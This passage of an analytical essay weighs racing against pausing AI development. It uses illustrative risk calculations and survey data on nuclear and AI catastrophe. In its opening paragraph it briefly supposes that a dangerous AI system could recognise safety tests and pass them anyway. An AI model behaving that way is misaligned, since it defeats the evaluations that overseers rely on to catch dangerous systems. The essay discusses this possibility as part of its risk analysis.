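Real research would yield something between perfect knowledge and none. Suppose that the tests available after the delay never stop a safe system and catch some share of the dangerous ones. Each ten percentage points of that share adds 0.5 to the value of waiting, so waiting beats racing once the tests catch more than 38% of dangerous systems. Even that may be hard to reach, because a dangerous system that recognised the tests could still pass them. If the tests also stopped a fifth of the safe systems, they would have to catch about 68% of the dangerous ones for waiting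 to beat racing.

The timing of a pause also matters if, as advocates of speed argue, safety research needs advanced models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which a later pause is better than an early one. In its model, safety knowledge *S* multiplies the danger of a given system by *e*^(−*S*), so more knowledge means less danger. That knowledge can lose value as systems improve. In one version, each unit of progress in capability halves the value of existing knowledge.

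In an illustration with invented numbers, an early pause produces 2 units of safety knowledge. A late pause, two units of progress later, produces 4 because stronger models make better research assistants. Without any safety knowledge, the first, second and third systems would pose risks of 1%, 2% and 6%.

| System | No pause | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.14% | 1% |
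| Second | 2% | 0.74% | 2% |
| Third | 6% | 3.6% | 0.11% |
| Total, roughly | 9% | 4.5% | 3.1% |

The late pause is better here because most of the danger comes from the third system, and three-quarters of the early knowledge is useless by then. If all three systems carried a danger of 1%, the early pause would be better, with a total of 1.1% against 2%. The illustration leaves out the danger of running a very capable system during the late pause, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes. According to the paper's summary, a later pause is better only when stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would have faded. A government following that advice would have to stop at the right moment, which is hard under the pressure of a race.

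Waiting can also fail because a rival moves first. The table shows how likely that must be for racing at once to become the better choice in the original example, where racing is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.6.

| What it is worth if the rival gets there first | Racing at once is better if the chance of this exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (the government loses its gains and nothing more) | 41% |
| −20 | 11% |
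| −100 (as bad as losing control) | 3% |

A government can justify waiting, even if a rival is quite likely to overtake it, when it considers the rival's victory only disappointing, but it can justify hardly any delay when it considers that victory as bad as losing control.

However, the value of 4.5 for racing is correct only if racing at once guarantees coming first, which is not certain. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of winning even if the government races, and that the rival's victory is worth −20. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 20, or about −2.9, and waiting is better unless it gives the rival more than a 38% chance of winning. Waiting can therefore raise the rival's chance by at most eight percentage points before racing becomes the better choice. Because this margin is small, waiting alone is only safe against a rival that is well behind or is also willing to wait.

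### What forecasters have said

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on the risk of nuclear war. Between March and May 2024, respondents estimated how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The last column shows each median converted to a ten-year probability, assuming that the danger is the same every year.

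| Who answered | Median | Middle half of the answers | Median over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 2.4% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 401 members of the American public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 4.9% |

These figures cover every cause of nuclear war, so they set a loose upper limit on the risk from AI. In the two-by-two table, the higher value of *q* gave a 9.5% chance of war from AI failures alone, about four times the specialists' median for all causes. Only about a quarter of the specialists gave answers that high. The lower value of *q*, which gave a 1% chance of war, is easier to reconcile with their median, although AI failures would still account for two-fifths of the total risk. This comparison supports the top row of the table.

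The ceiling could be too low for two reasons. Williams and colleagues counted only wars that kill more than 10 million people, while the formula includes smaller wars. They also did the survey before armed forces gave general models to millions of staff or used AI to help choose thousands of targets in Iran.

The survey also asked about "inadvertent" detonations by 2030, in which a country launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack. This is the closest match to the false warnings that AI might produce. The specialists' median was 1.3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.1% to 10%. The superforecasters' median was 0.1%. But the definition leaves out a war that begins with an AI error and turns nuclear because a correctly informed leader decides to use the weapons. A fight over a boarded Chinese ship could have escalated this way.

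Assuming that missile submarines would become easier to detect didn't change the median participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe, though Shanahan and others regard such detection as one of AI's main dangers. Assuming a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to which the median specialist gave a 25% chance by 2030, roughly doubled the forecast. The number of wars in which AI is used near nuclear forces may therefore matter more than how capable the AI is.

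The median specialist thought six policies together, including a secure communications network between leaders and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch, would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If they also halved *q*, the fielding risk in the bottom row would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. But the median forecast gave the network only a 15% chance of being set up, so a planner can't count on the lower figure.

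The broadest survey on AI risk is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The median is above the 2% at which waiting becomes better than racing in the earlier example, but the answers vary so widely that an estimate of 0% would favor racing and one of 70% would favor waiting.

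Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers were much closer together. The median was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates add almost no evidence, because the models were trained on what people have written, probably including the surveys, and Kauk doubts that their answers are independent judgements.

The researchers' 5% is not an estimate of the racing risk, because it has no time limit, it includes disasters unrelated to a race, and nobody asked the researchers how much racing adds. If racing accounts for half of the 5%, the racing risk is 2.5%. If AI failures account for a tenth of the specialists' 2.4% nuclear risk over ten years, and *w* is 0.5, the fielding risk is 0.12%. Under these assumptions, racing is about 20 times as dangerous as fielding.

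Other respondents to the same surveys would reach the opposite conclusion. If a nuclear specialist gave 18.5% and attributes half of that to AI, and an AI researcher gave 1% and attributes half of that to racing, the risk is 2.3% from fielding and 0.5% from racing. Both shares are guesses, and changing them can reverse the ranking even if the published forecasts stay the same.

The newest survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, five risks still did, including "weapons & cyberattacks" and "power centralization". But the survey counted either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe. The botnet that Amodei feared would qualify because of its cost, even though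 people could recover from it. The survey's results are a good reason to take AI risks seriously, but they can't show which of the two strategies is safer.

These forecasts are all difficult to check against events. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack came, but if the estimate was right, there was still an 80% chance of that outcome.

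Discussion hasn't brought forecasters closer together either. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months to persuade each other and a reward for good arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views. They disagreed most about AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters would more than quadruple their estimate of the probability of extinction through AI if AGI or something similarly powerful arrived by 2070. Some of the disagreement was therefore about when AGI would arrive.
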